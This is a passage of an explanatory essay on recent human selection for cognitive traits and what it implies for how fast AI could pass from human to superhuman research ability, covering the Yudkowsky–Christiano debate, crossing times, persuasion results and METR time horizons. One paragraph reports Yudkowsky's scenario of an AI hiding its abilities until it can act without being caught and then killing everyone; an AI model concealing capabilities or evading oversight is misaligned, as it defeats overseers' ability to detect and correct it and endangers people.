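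Based on the measured genetic score, Kong and colleagues estimate a loss of 0.04 IQ points per decade. If the genetic variants that the score doesn't capture changed in the same way, the loss would be 0.30 points per decade. Even the larger figure is a tenth the size of the Flynn effect, which runs in the opposite direction.

A larger British study, *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022), examined 33 polygenic scores in 409,629 people and found a similar pattern. Scores that predict more education and higher earnings were associated with having fewer children, in both the participants' generation and their parents'. The effects were strongest among people with low incomes and little schooling, and they reversed among mothers aged 22 or older.

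Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain this with an economic model. A higher wage makes children more affordable, but it also makes each hour of childcare cost more in lost earnings. In a simple version of the model, the effect of a higher wage on the appeal of another child is

$$-b\,(1-\sigma)\,Y^{-\sigma}$$

where $b$ is the time a child takes, $Y$ is income and $\sigma$ is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If $\sigma$ is below 1, higher wages discourage having children, but less so as income rises. That matches the stronger effects among poorer people. The model also predicts stronger effects for single parents, who have less time, and people without a partner did show stronger effects.

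Some of this apparent selection may still reflect family background or ancestry, because comparisons within families haven't clearly confirmed it.

The direction of selection can even differ between men and women. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (Meitern and Hõrak, 2025) used population records for people born between 1925 and 1977. Women with only primary schooling had the most children throughout, averaging 0.4 more than women with higher education. But among men born since the 1950s, the better educated had more children. The study measured schooling rather than genes, and missing records of fatherhood may exaggerate the result for men.

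Selection on these traits therefore depends on schools, wages and the age at which people have children. All of these can change within a lifetime, so a trend from one century is a poor guide to the next thousand years. Kong and colleagues suggest that the decline may be part of a cycle, since variants that favour education must have been an advantage at some point in human evolution.

### Why wasn't intelligence already at its maximum?

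If selection can raise cognitive scores within a few thousand years, and intelligence is useful everywhere, it's surprising that earlier selection left so much room. One answer is that a trait can always be useful and still not be worth increasing. Suppose that a trait at level $z$ changes reproductive success by

$$w(z) = Bz - \tfrac{1}{2}cz^2$$

where $B$ is the benefit of each unit and $c$ is how fast the costs build up. Selection then moves the average toward $B/c$ and stops, because beyond that point another unit costs more than it adds. If a new way of life doubles $B$, the best level doubles too, and the trait starts to rise again. When 2% of the remaining gap closes each generation, half of it closes in about 1,000 years. A rise that slows and stops, as the cognitive scores did, is what this model predicts after a change in living conditions. It isn't the only explanation, since the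 benefit might also have fallen again.

**Energy.** The brain is about 2% of an adult's weight and uses about 20% of the energy the body burns at rest. Kuzawa and colleagues (2014) estimated that it uses about two-thirds of a child's resting energy at around age five, when the rest of the body grows slowly. Where food was scarce, some children could have died because their brains needed more energy.

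Animal experiments have shown that such costs are real. Kotrschal and colleagues (2013) bred guppies for larger or smaller brains, and within two generations the two groups differed in brain size by about 9%. The large-brained females did better on a number-learning test, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer offspring. These costs may apply less to the genetic variants behind human test scores, because many of those variants may affect how the brain works without making it bigger.

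A common explanation for difficult human births is that walking upright favours a narrow pelvis, which limits the size of a baby's head. Dunsworth and colleagues (2012) argued that the real limit is how much energy a mother can supply during pregnancy. Either way, the brain can do most of its growing after birth. A newborn's brain is less than 30% of its adult size, compared with about 40% in chimpanzees. A limit on brain size at birth may therefore not set a firm limit on adult intelligence.

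**Psychiatric risk.** Over the last 10,000 years, the schizophrenia score fell while the intelligence-test score rose. If the variants that raise ability also raised the risk of schizophrenia, the two scores should have increased together. In Iceland, Kong and colleagues found that the schizophrenia score was falling by 0.008 SD per decade among people born since 1940, and the schooling score was falling too. The scores moved in opposite directions in one period and together in another, so they aren't tied by a fixed trade-off.

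The genetic links with autism and anorexia are more plausible signs of a trade-off. Reich speculates that milder forms of the traits behind schizophrenia and bipolar disorder might have helped people in societies that valued religious visions. He adds that the variants that raise the risk of these disorders tend to be rare, which suggests that most are harmful.

Selection may have gone no further because intelligence made little difference to how many children people raised. Reich noted that the Bible and Homer praise strength, courage, piety and beauty far more than intelligence. Patel objected that much of the Hebrew Bible dates from the period when selection on the intelligence-test score was strongest. This is a good objection because the qualities a society admires needn't be the ones that lead to more surviving children.

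How a society distributes wealth may matter more. Abdellaoui and colleagues note that most hunter-gatherer societies known today are fairly equal, and that farming brought stored surpluses, specialised jobs and large differences in wealth. A skilled planner can more easily turn ability into a lasting advantage for her children if she can own land and grain. Social rules can also keep genetic differences from having much effect. In Europe, the heritability of women's schooling rose from about 5% for those born in 1900–1909 to 58% for those born in 1980–1989, perhaps because more women could study for as long as their abilities and interests allowed.

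This is still a conjecture about the distant past. Foragers had to know how to find and process food, build shelters and make fire, often in very small groups, so ability might have mattered a great deal to them.

### If knowledge is shared, does individual ability matter less?

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe most of their achievements to a collective brain. Each generation learns techniques that no individual could have invented, and larger, better-connected populations keep and improve more of them. Derex and colleagues (2013) tested part of this idea by having groups of 2 to 16 people play a computer game in which they made arrowheads and fishing nets. Larger groups preserved the more complex design better and improved designs more often.

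The collective-brain hypothesis doesn't clearly predict whether selection on individual ability will strengthen or weaken as societies grow. Selection could weaken, or even reverse, as people specialise, since a potter who can buy bread doesn't need to know how to farm. But a growing stock of knowledge could also favour people who learn quickly, because there is more worth learning.

Reich thinks Henrich might have expected hunter-gatherers to have high scores and complex societies to select against high scores. In the ancient-DNA data, scores instead rose until 2,000 years ago, which counts against the idea that specialisation soon made high ability a disadvantage. Scores have not risen since. This fits the idea that shared knowledge eventually weakened selection, but it fits several other explanations equally well.

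### Why time matters more than population size

Patel suggested that selection became visible in the Bronze Age because the population had become large enough. Reich disagreed. A larger population lets selection act on weaker advantages, since in a population of 1,000, chance swamps any advantage smaller than about 0.1% per generation. But variants with such weak advantages spread too slowly to explain changes within a few thousand years. A variant with a 0.01% advantage needs about 46,000 generations, or 1.3 million years, to go from 1% to 50% of the population.

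Population size matters more when a trait, such as the ability to digest milk as an adult, depends on one new mutation. Reich estimates that each person has about 30 new mutations, so today's 8 billion people produce 240 billion per generation, or about 80 for every position in the genome. At that rate, each position would mutate only about once in 100 generations in a population of a million, although Reich says a population that size would produce every possible mutation within a few generations. In a population of 10,000, each position would mutate only about once in 10,000 generations. Hawks and colleagues were therefore right that population growth can speed up this kind of evolution.

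People already carry thousands of variants that affect cognition, so selection can act without waiting for a new mutation, but it needs enough generations to change the variants' frequencies. Reich and his colleagues searched the genomes of about 30,000 African Americans for signs of selection since their ancestors were taken to America, and found none. Those ancestors had endured slavery and a completely new environment, but even a 2% advantage per generation would have added up to only about 10% in five generations, too little to detect.

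## What can human evolution tell us about the distance from human to superhuman AI?

Human evolution is the only known process that has produced minds able to do science, so people who forecast AI often use it as evidence. Some conclude that the range of human intelligence is narrow and that AI will cross it quickly. Others conclude that human intelligence is far below any limit, or that AI will improve gradually because human ability did.

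### The case for a narrow human range

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked whether an AI system that improves its own design would keep making large gains. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, draws on the evolution of early humans for much of his answer. His argument has four steps:

1. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but their overall layout is much the same, and only a few hundred thousand generations separate the two species.
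2. These modest changes brought enormous gains in what humans could do.
3. Later improvements didn't take longer than earlier ones. About 3.2 million years passed between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans.
4. Minds therefore don't become steeply harder to improve around the human level, and AI progress shouldn't slow down there.

Yudkowsky adds that people misjudge AI because their everyday scale of intelligence runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. The two are close together on a scale that runs from rocks through bacteria, spiders, lizards, mice and chimpanzees to humans. An AI system could seem stuck below the village idiot's level for years, then pass Einstein's soon after reaching the village idiot's.

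However, whether the human range is narrow depends on the scale. It is wide by brain volume, where people three standard deviations below and above the average differ by about 800 cubic centimetres, nearly as much as an average person differs from a chimpanzee. Brain volume is a poor measure of ability, but achievement can also make the range look wide. On a scale of open physics problems solved, mice, chimpanzees and nearly all humans score zero, so almost the whole scale lies between most people and Einstein. Forecasters need to know how much work it takes to get an AI system from one level to the next, and evolution is only indirect evidence about that.

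The best reason to expect a short distance from human to superhuman AI is that von Neumann's brain had the same basic design as an average person's. Yudkowsky points out that von Neumann doesn't seem to have needed a brain even twice the usual size.

Part of Yudkowsky's evidence against diminishing returns concerns the brain's energy use. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work with less energy. If extra thinking brought little benefit, selection would favour a smaller brain, just as people whose rooms are already bright enough spend less on lighting when bulbs become more efficient. Early human brains grew instead, so the benefits of extra thinking must have outweighed the energy it used. But brains reached roughly their present size by 300,000 years ago. By the same reasoning, the benefits of still larger brains stopped outweighing the drawbacks at about the human level. Yudkowsky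 suggests that difficult births may have limited growth, but accepts that the benefits may also have levelled off.

How long each improvement took is also a poor measure of its difficulty. The genetic score for intelligence-test results rose by about 0.74 SD in the last 10,000 years. Five million years at that rate would have raised it by 370 SD, far more than existing variants could supply. Selection that strong must have been rare, so the fossil record may mostly reflect how often greater intelligence was an advantage. Yudkowsky partly acknowledges this problem when he allows that selection on brains probably intensified after *Homo erectus*. If so, the later gains were large because a lot of selection went into them, and they don't show that such gains are easy to achieve.

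Human intelligence might also be the result of extraordinary luck, and we wouldn't notice, because nobody exists to observe the planets where it failed to evolve. Yudkowsky answers by imagining lockpickers with five hours to open five locks, each of which normally takes much longer. The few who succeed will have spent about an hour on each lock on average, however hard it was. Very unlikely steps in the evolution of intelligence should likewise be spread fairly evenly over the history of life. The few million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans are too short to contain such a step. This is a good reason to think the change from one to the other didn't require extraordinary luck, but it doesn't show how much intelligence increased.

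### Christiano's reply

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that the jump from chimpanzees to humans is misleading as evidence about AI progress, and he later debated the argument with Yudkowsky (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He thinks chimpanzees lack technology because natural selection wasn't favouring the ability to make it. Selection therefore hadn't used up the easy improvements, and a simple change could make chimpanzees much better at it. Phones similarly became much better torches when manufacturers added a camera flash.

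AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise fairly steadily, with systems somewhat below human level already doing a lot of valuable work. He adds that selection favours different traits at different times, which is why *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a later forum post, calls this the "changing selection pressures argument".

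Yudkowsky replied that selection didn't favour early humans for building nuclear power plants either. It favoured people who could make hand axes and water pouches and outwit their rivals, yet their descendants mastered physics, chemistry and metallurgy with much the same brains. He concluded that a fairly small number of genetic changes to a chimpanzee-like brain can make it capable in many fields at once. AI developers might find a similarly general design before weaker systems have had time to transform the economy.

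This reply shows that such a change was possible, but it doesn't show that AI developers would find a similar one late. According to a comment on the forum post *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*, simple changes of this kind must have existed, since humans evolved, and the open question is whether AI developers would overlook similar ones.

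Developers deliberately look for such changes, so they will probably find the easy ones while their systems are still weak and the gains are small. But they could miss a change that helps only in very large systems, or one that improves an ability their tests don't measure. Christiano's reply is therefore a reason to think a sudden jump is less likely, but it doesn't rule one out.

### Did culture make the difference?

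Humans may have pulled ahead of chimpanzees mainly because they began to accumulate knowledge, an objection Yudkowsky takes seriously. The Moon landing depended on a huge population with language and writing, so citing it overstates the advantage of one human brain over one chimpanzee brain. If a species can begin accumulating knowledge only once, brains better than ours might not bring another gain of that size.

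A simple model shows how large the gain could be. Suppose that each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and inherits a share $r$ of what the previous generation knew. The stock of knowledge then settles at

$$K = 1 + rK, \qquad \text{so} \qquad K = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

If each generation adds one unit of knowledge and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows, a species that passes on half ends up with 2 units, one that passes on 90% has 10, and one that passes on 99% has 100, even though individuals are equally inventive in all three cases. A modest improvement in teaching or memory could therefore multiply what a species knows.

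Yudkowsky doubts that humans have used up this kind of gain. He thinks we may be only 1% of the way past the threshold, because we can't copy ourselves or transfer complete skills between minds, as AI systems might. In the model, perfect copying would let knowledge grow without limit, but only by one unit per generation, so progress would depend on the speed of discovery. How much AI systems would gain from better copying depends on how much knowledge people now lose, which nobody has measured.

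In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope rejects the comparison between human evolution and AI. Pope argues that animals learn a great deal during their lives, but almost all of it is lost when they die. Humans leapt ahead when culture let them pass much more of it on. AI training doesn't have this problem, so he sees no reason to expect a similar "sharp left turn", or sudden jump, in an AI system's abilities.

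Jan Kulveit, in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, disputes this history. Many animals pass on information. For example, young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. In two regions of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons fire both when a monkey acts and when it watches another animal do the same thing, so monkeys seem well equipped to learn by imitation. If passing on more knowledge would have brought huge benefits, it is odd that monkeys didn't do more of it. Kulveit suggests that the decisive event may have been when ideas began to spread and evolve in their own right, which led to fire, language and trade.

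Kulveit doesn't think this gives a clear lesson for AI. Human genes have been adapting to culture for about ten thousand generations, so the traits of living people are poor evidence of what started the process. Similarly, chihuahuas are harmless because people bred them to be, which doesn't show that the wolves they descend from were harmless. If anything, Kulveit thinks culture is a reason to expect sudden change, because a single discovery could have started the process.

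A reader's reply to his post adds that *Homo sapiens* spent most of its 300,000 years hunting and gathering with tools much like those of its relatives, and took up farming and writing only recently. This timing suggests that better brains weren't the immediate cause of most technological progress, which seriously weakens the second step of Yudkowsky's argument. But culture can't explain why von Neumann achieved so much more than classmates who inherited the same knowledge. Comparing people with each other therefore gives better evidence about returns to individual ability than comparing humans with chimpanzees.

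### Natural selection and training

The problems that are hard for natural selection also differ from those that are hard for engineers. Selection can't plan ahead, which is one reason freely rotating wheels are so rare in living things. Selection is also slow, and Yudkowsky calculates that a mutation with a 3% advantage takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. He infers that each improvement to a mind should be no harder for engineers than it was for evolution.

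He would be astonished if engineers took 80 years to match *Homo erectus* and another 90 to match modern humans, because the two species share most of their brain structure. He compares human intelligence to the icing on a cake and doesn't expect engineers who can bake the cake to struggle with the icing.

However, AI developers haven't started by building the general abilities that all primates share. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky described GPT-3, a language model that could already write passable essays, as less deeply general than a chimpanzee. He thinks that training like GPT-3's picks up shallow patterns far faster than evolution changes genes. AI systems can therefore have some human skills while lacking others that every primate has, and the order in which evolution produced those skills is a poor guide to which ones developers will find hardest.

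### Is there room at the top?

Patel argued to Reich that human evolution had to select for more than intelligence. In the ancient-DNA data, the signals for immune traits were much stronger than those for intelligence, and people also needed to stay sane and get enough food. If intelligence always competed with such demands, selection may have left it far below what a brain could reach. Patel said AI developers don't have to build an immune system, and that intelligence is the only goal of training. Reich added that they also have plenty of energy to put into it.

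Reich agreed that intelligence and many other traits could go higher than they do in people today. For example, he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that someone with every height-increasing variant would be as tall as a tall building, though no such person will ever exist. He said stronger selection would very likely move the average of any of these traits, but there would probably be "very strong negatives". He didn't say what the negatives of much higher intelligence would be, or whether they would apply to machines.

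Patel's claim about training is only roughly true. He partly withdrew it after saying that developers don't have to worry about making AI systems the equivalent of schizophrenic. Developers also train their systems to follow instructions, avoid harm and run cheaply. These aims can compete with intelligence, although they are very different from the demands on a human body.

The claim that selection acted more strongly on other traits than on intelligence is also uncertain, because selection on immune traits is easier to detect. Reich still guesses that immune traits were the most strongly selected.

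Even if Patel is right about brains, it doesn't follow that AI will go far beyond them. Genetic headroom comes from variants that people already carry, whereas an AI system's limits depend on algorithms, hardware and data. Machines might surpass human brains even if those were already as good as brains can be, as aircraft surpass birds. It's also possible that brains could be far better but AI developers still wouldn't know how to build anything comparable.

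It would, however, be a strange coincidence if the limit for machines were just above the level human brains have reached. Yudkowsky similarly says there is no known reason for progress to become sharply harder just after the human level. Patel's argument is therefore a fair reason to doubt that AI will stop near the human level, but not a reason to expect AI to pass that level quickly.

### From gradual selection to smooth progress in AI

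Evidence suggests that no single genetic change produced human ability. If ability rose through small shifts in thousands of genetic variants, the argument goes, then intelligence may have no thresholds, and AI should also improve in small steps. Some people conclude that everyone will have plenty of time to see superhuman AI coming.

Small genetic steps don't guarantee small steps in what a species can do. Christiano himself argues that traits change steadily while selection acts on them directly, but that other abilities can change abruptly as a side effect. Yudkowsky's example from AI is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. He argues that it added only a little to existing techniques, yet broke the trend in how well computers played.

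Even a smooth change can be very fast. In 1942, Enrico Fermi started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction by slowly pulling out a control rod. Each neutron then led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was this slow only because a few of the new neutrons appeared after a delay. Yudkowsky notes that if each neutron had led to an average of 1.0006 immediate ones, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. This growth would still have followed a smooth exponential curve, but 1,200 times as fast.

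In selection, too, the number and size of the steps don't determine how long they take. The 0.74 SD rise in the intelligence-test score took 10,000 years, but a livestock breeder who bred only from the half of a herd with the highest scores on some trait would raise the average score by about 0.8 SD in one generation. Both changes consist of small shifts in many existing variants.

Some people who expect smooth progress in AI still expect it to be fast. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, compared with about 3% in recent times, so even his slow scenario would be far faster than any economic change in history.

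Yudkowsky thinks AI's effects could be abrupt even if the technology advances smoothly. He expects ordinary economic growth to continue until a superintelligent system suddenly kills everyone. He argues that a slightly weaker system might have little effect because regulations would keep it out of much of the economy, or because it would hide its abilities until it could act without being caught. This is only a possible scenario, but it shows why a smooth rise in ability needn't give people much warning.

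### How much should the 2026 findings change anyone's mind?

Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view has little reason to change it. The ancient-DNA study covers directional selection over the last 10,000 years, about 0.2% of the roughly five million years in which human brains grew to their present size. It found shifts in the frequency of existing genetic variants among people who already had modern brains, so it provides almost no evidence about how hard those brains were to produce.

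The findings do weaken one of his supporting arguments. Yudkowsky was shocked by the 2007 claim that human evolution had sped up a hundredfold, and he considered whether such strong selection could have hidden steeply diminishing returns. He argued that it couldn't, because mutations with tiny benefits hardly ever spread. A new mutation with an advantage of $s$, in a population of $N$, has

$$\text{chance of spreading to everyone} \approx 2s, \qquad \text{time needed} \approx \frac{2\ln N}{s} \text{ generations}$$

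This limit doesn't apply to variants that are already common. In the earlier example of 1,000 equal variants, a shift of 1.1 percentage points at each raised the average score by one SD. Selection can produce that shift in 100 generations even if each variant has an advantage of only about 0.045%. In a population of 10,000, a new mutation with that advantage would have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of spreading to everyone, and would take about 41,000 generations to do so. Selection on existing variants can therefore raise a trait considerably even when each variant brings almost no benefit. This removes one reason to rule out diminishing returns, but it isn't evidence that they occurred.

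The 2026 findings should make someone who agrees with Patel slightly more confident. Suppose they are 70% sure that human intelligence is well below any biological limit, and that proof of a recent rise in ability is twice as likely to be found if they are right. Such proof would make them 82% sure. The findings aren't proof, because selection may have favoured some other trait, such as planning ahead or low body fat. Suppose that explanation is equally likely whether or not they are right and, if they are wrong, as likely as a rise in ability. Then the findings should make them only 78% sure. Even 78% is too high, because the existence of people far above average had already shown that the average wasn't a limit.

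There is good evidence for the gradualist account of how human genes changed, but it provides almost no support for a forecast about AI. The genetic steps were small whatever trait was selected, so uncertainty about the trait matters less here. However, the genetic score for intelligence-test performance rose fastest in the Bronze Age and has hardly changed in the last 2,000 years, so human evolution is not a precedent for AI improving at a steady rate.

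## How quickly have AI systems passed through the human range?

The history of AI shows more directly than evolution how much work separates typical human performance from the best. For many tasks, we know roughly when machines first matched an ordinary person and when they first matched or beat the top performers. The crossing time is the time between those two dates.

Researchers measure how quickly AI systems passed through the human range on a task by setting the scores of a typical and a top human performer, then finding when the best machine first reached each score. The time between those two dates does not depend on how the scale is spaced between the scores, so this method avoids the problem of unequal steps on the IQ scale.

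They still have to decide who counts as typical, and chess shows how much this matters. Chess players have Elo ratings, which depend on their results against one another. A player rated $D$ points below an opponent has an expected score per game of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{D/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A beginner has a rating of about 800, an average player 1500 and a professional 2200. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, estimates that a program played at about 800 in 1957. In 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2902, higher than any human rating before or since. (IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but winning one match doesn't establish a higher rating.)

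The crossing therefore took about 49 years from beginner level, at an average of 43 points a year. At that pace, it would have taken about 33 years from the level of an average player and about 16 from professional level. Professional level is the better starting point for forecasts about AI research, because most adults can't do that research at all.

### Decades for games, three years for images

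AI Impacts dated the crossing for several other tasks:

| Task | Lower level | Upper level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Better than any human, 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Close to the world champion, 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Better than any human, 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft (a video game) | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | about 20 |
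| Detecting diabetic eye disease | Just below a specialist, 1996 | Level with specialists, 2016 | 20 |
| Classifying photographs (ImageNet) | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

Many of these dates are rough. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about early programs, which didn't play in tournaments. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) calls its data somewhat unreliable. The program Chinook took the draughts title in 1994 without ever beating the champion, Marion Tinsley, who drew six games with it and then withdrew because he had cancer.

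Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, notes that DeepMind's AlphaStar compares less well with people if the rules stop it from giving commands faster than they can. For eye disease, Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, gives a crossing time of about ten years, but the dates given are twenty years apart. Even the longer period covers only the last part of the human range, because the first program was already close to specialist level.

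AI crossed the human range fastest on ImageNet, an image-classification task, but the estimate of that range relies on very few people. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people tried the task, which allows five guesses per picture. Their median error rate was 19%. AlexNet, a neural network, achieved 15.3% in 2012, and another network reached 4.5% in 2015, slightly better than a trained person's 5.1%. But the best of the five volunteers had an error rate of only 11%. If that person counts as typical, AlexNet hadn't yet entered the human range, and the crossing took less than three years.

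Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, argued from the history of chess and Go that general AI would also take some time to get from basic competence to the level of an AI researcher. This is evidence against Yudkowsky's view that a village idiot and Einstein are very close together on the scale of intelligence. *Where the falling Einstein meets the rising mouse*, an essay whose author had earlier found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, accepts that Grace's evidence points the other way.

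Grace also suggested why general AI might pass through the human range faster than chess programs did. Chess programs gained only 30–60 Elo points each time their hardware doubled. Among people, brain size has an SD of about 10% and a correlation of roughly 1/3 with intelligence. Doubling brain size would be an increase of about 7 SDs, which would correspond to about 2 SDs of intelligence, or perhaps 300 Elo points. The estimate is weak because a correlation among people with similar brains may not hold for a brain twice the size, and Grace calls its inputs problematic.

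The number of years AI takes to cross the human range also depends on how fast hardware and investment grow. Work on chess began when computers were extremely slow, so the 49 years it took are a poor forecast for a field with vastly more computing power and money. Chess does show that progress needn't slow above the human range. By July 2020 the best chess program had a rating of 3558, a gain of about 47 points a year since 2006. A human with the record rating of 2882 would expect to score about 2% against it, although ratings from games between programs are only roughly comparable with human ones.

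### Recent crossings

The Virology Capabilities Test is one of the few recent tests that rank AI systems against a range of experts. It covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments, and is hard even for specialists. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an expert score of 21.1% on the 107 questions that don't require images.

OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, released in 2023, scored 16.8%, which put it at the 43rd percentile of experts. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, at the 94th percentile. If expert scores are normally distributed, this is a rise from 0.18 SDs below the average expert to 1.55 above, or 1.7 SDs in under two years. Some experts still scored higher than o3, so it had not passed the whole human range, but the rise was very fast given that it began near the middle of a group of specialists.

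At the same pace, a model would be 6 SDs above the average expert by around 2030. Only one expert in a billion would perform at that level, and there are far fewer than a billion virologists, so no human performance could confirm the figure.

Progress in competitive programming was even faster. OpenAI released o1-preview, o1 and o3 between September 2024 and April 2025, and each was about 1 SD better than the one before on Codeforces, a site that hosts programming contests.

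Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and 35 in 2025, which was enough for a gold medal. These scores are roughly 1.1 and 1.7 standard deviations above the average of the contestants Agarwal and Gaule studied. The 2024 score isn't directly comparable with contestants' scores, because the system spent up to three days on some problems and contestants get nine hours for all six.

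Persuasion is less dependent on questions with known answers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people discuss a British policy question by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. They then measured how far the conversation moved people's agreement with a stated position on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated:

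| Persuader | Average shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| AI systems | 12.9 |

The AI systems led the debaters by more than the debaters led ordinary people. Much of the AI systems' lead came from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held an AI system to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against the AI. This shows that machines can pass the best humans by producing more, without making better use of each word.

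In a separate experiment, an AI system raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did. But among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The study can't show how long AI systems took to cross the human range, because it didn't test a series of older systems on the same task.

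### Time horizons as a second measure

Few tests have scores for people across the range of human ability. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, requires only a measure of how long tasks take people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, averages the times of their successful attempts, and fits an S-shaped curve to an AI system's success rate as tasks get longer. Changes in the horizon show how fast AI systems are improving, but no point on its scale corresponds to the best human.

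METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news site The Information in reporting that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and GPT-6 Astra is no longer OpenAI's newest model. Its successor came out three days before METR's update, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

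A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. If that continued, it would go from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year in about 20 months.

The strongest models have become hard to measure because METR needs tasks that they fail. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) said in January that its suite had relatively few such tasks left, and METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the confidence interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. The November update added much longer tasks to address this.

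Errors in the human times matter less for the pace. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimated that correcting for them might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though anything from 0% to 60% was possible. A 30% cut is half a doubling, which would delay the trend by about two months.

Developers could also raise the horizon by training on similar tasks, even unintentionally. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that their topics were public. A reader replied that six years of results and similar trends in other data also support the exponential trend. This is a fair defence of the overall trend, but it gives less reason to trust any one model's result.

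### Why passing a test isn't passing a profession

AI systems' abilities are very uneven compared with people's. METR (2026) found that time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, and estimated that one leading model had a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. A model can therefore outperform most experts on a written virology test without being able to replace a virologist.

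METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check, and the human completion times come from people new to the project. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these conditions select for tasks that suit AI, and that forecasts based on METR's horizons greatly overestimate what AI systems can do in real research.

Figures from inside AI companies partly support this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two to three hours rather than a week. Part of the gap may be because OpenAI's staff know their own projects, and a task that takes them three hours might take a newcomer much longer. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing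 some kinds of code.

Progress on this real work was still fast. In October the agents succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, compared with 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. The length of task they could complete at these success rates therefore more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds much slower growth at an 80% success rate, a threshold that matters more for work that nobody checks.

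Research also depends on judgement, which is hard to score. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems with automatic checks, but they may wait months to learn whether a research direction was good.

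Because AI's abilities are uneven, the time it takes to cross the human range in a whole profession depends on when the count starts. Suppose a job needs ten skills, AI reaches typical human level in one more of them each year, and it takes two years to go from typical to top level in each. AI then matches the best workers at all ten skills 11 years after it first matches a typical worker at one. But it takes nine of those years to become at least typical at all ten. By then it has reached top level in eight of them, and it needs only two more years for the rest.

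The step from matching a typical professional to surpassing the best could therefore be short even if the whole transition is slow, provided the last skills improve as quickly as the earlier ones did. If the last skill is research judgement, this step could take much longer, because developers have little feedback to train on.

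## How far is it from a typical researcher to a superhuman one?

To use differences between human researchers to estimate how far AI has to go, a forecaster has to estimate how far each step of technical progress moves an AI system up the range of human research ability, and how much more research gets done at each higher point. Forecasters usually measure technical progress in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. A new algorithm that gets the same performance from a tenth of the computation raises effective compute tenfold on the same hardware. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI trends, calls inputs such as compute rough proxies for ability, and says that people who estimate how much compute it would take to match the best AI researchers are relying on "vibes".

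### Greenblatt's estimate

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated how much progress a company would make in the first year after AI systems fully automate its AI research, assuming it goes as fast as it can. His median guess was that better algorithms would increase effective compute a millionfold, about as much as five years of progress at the recent pace.

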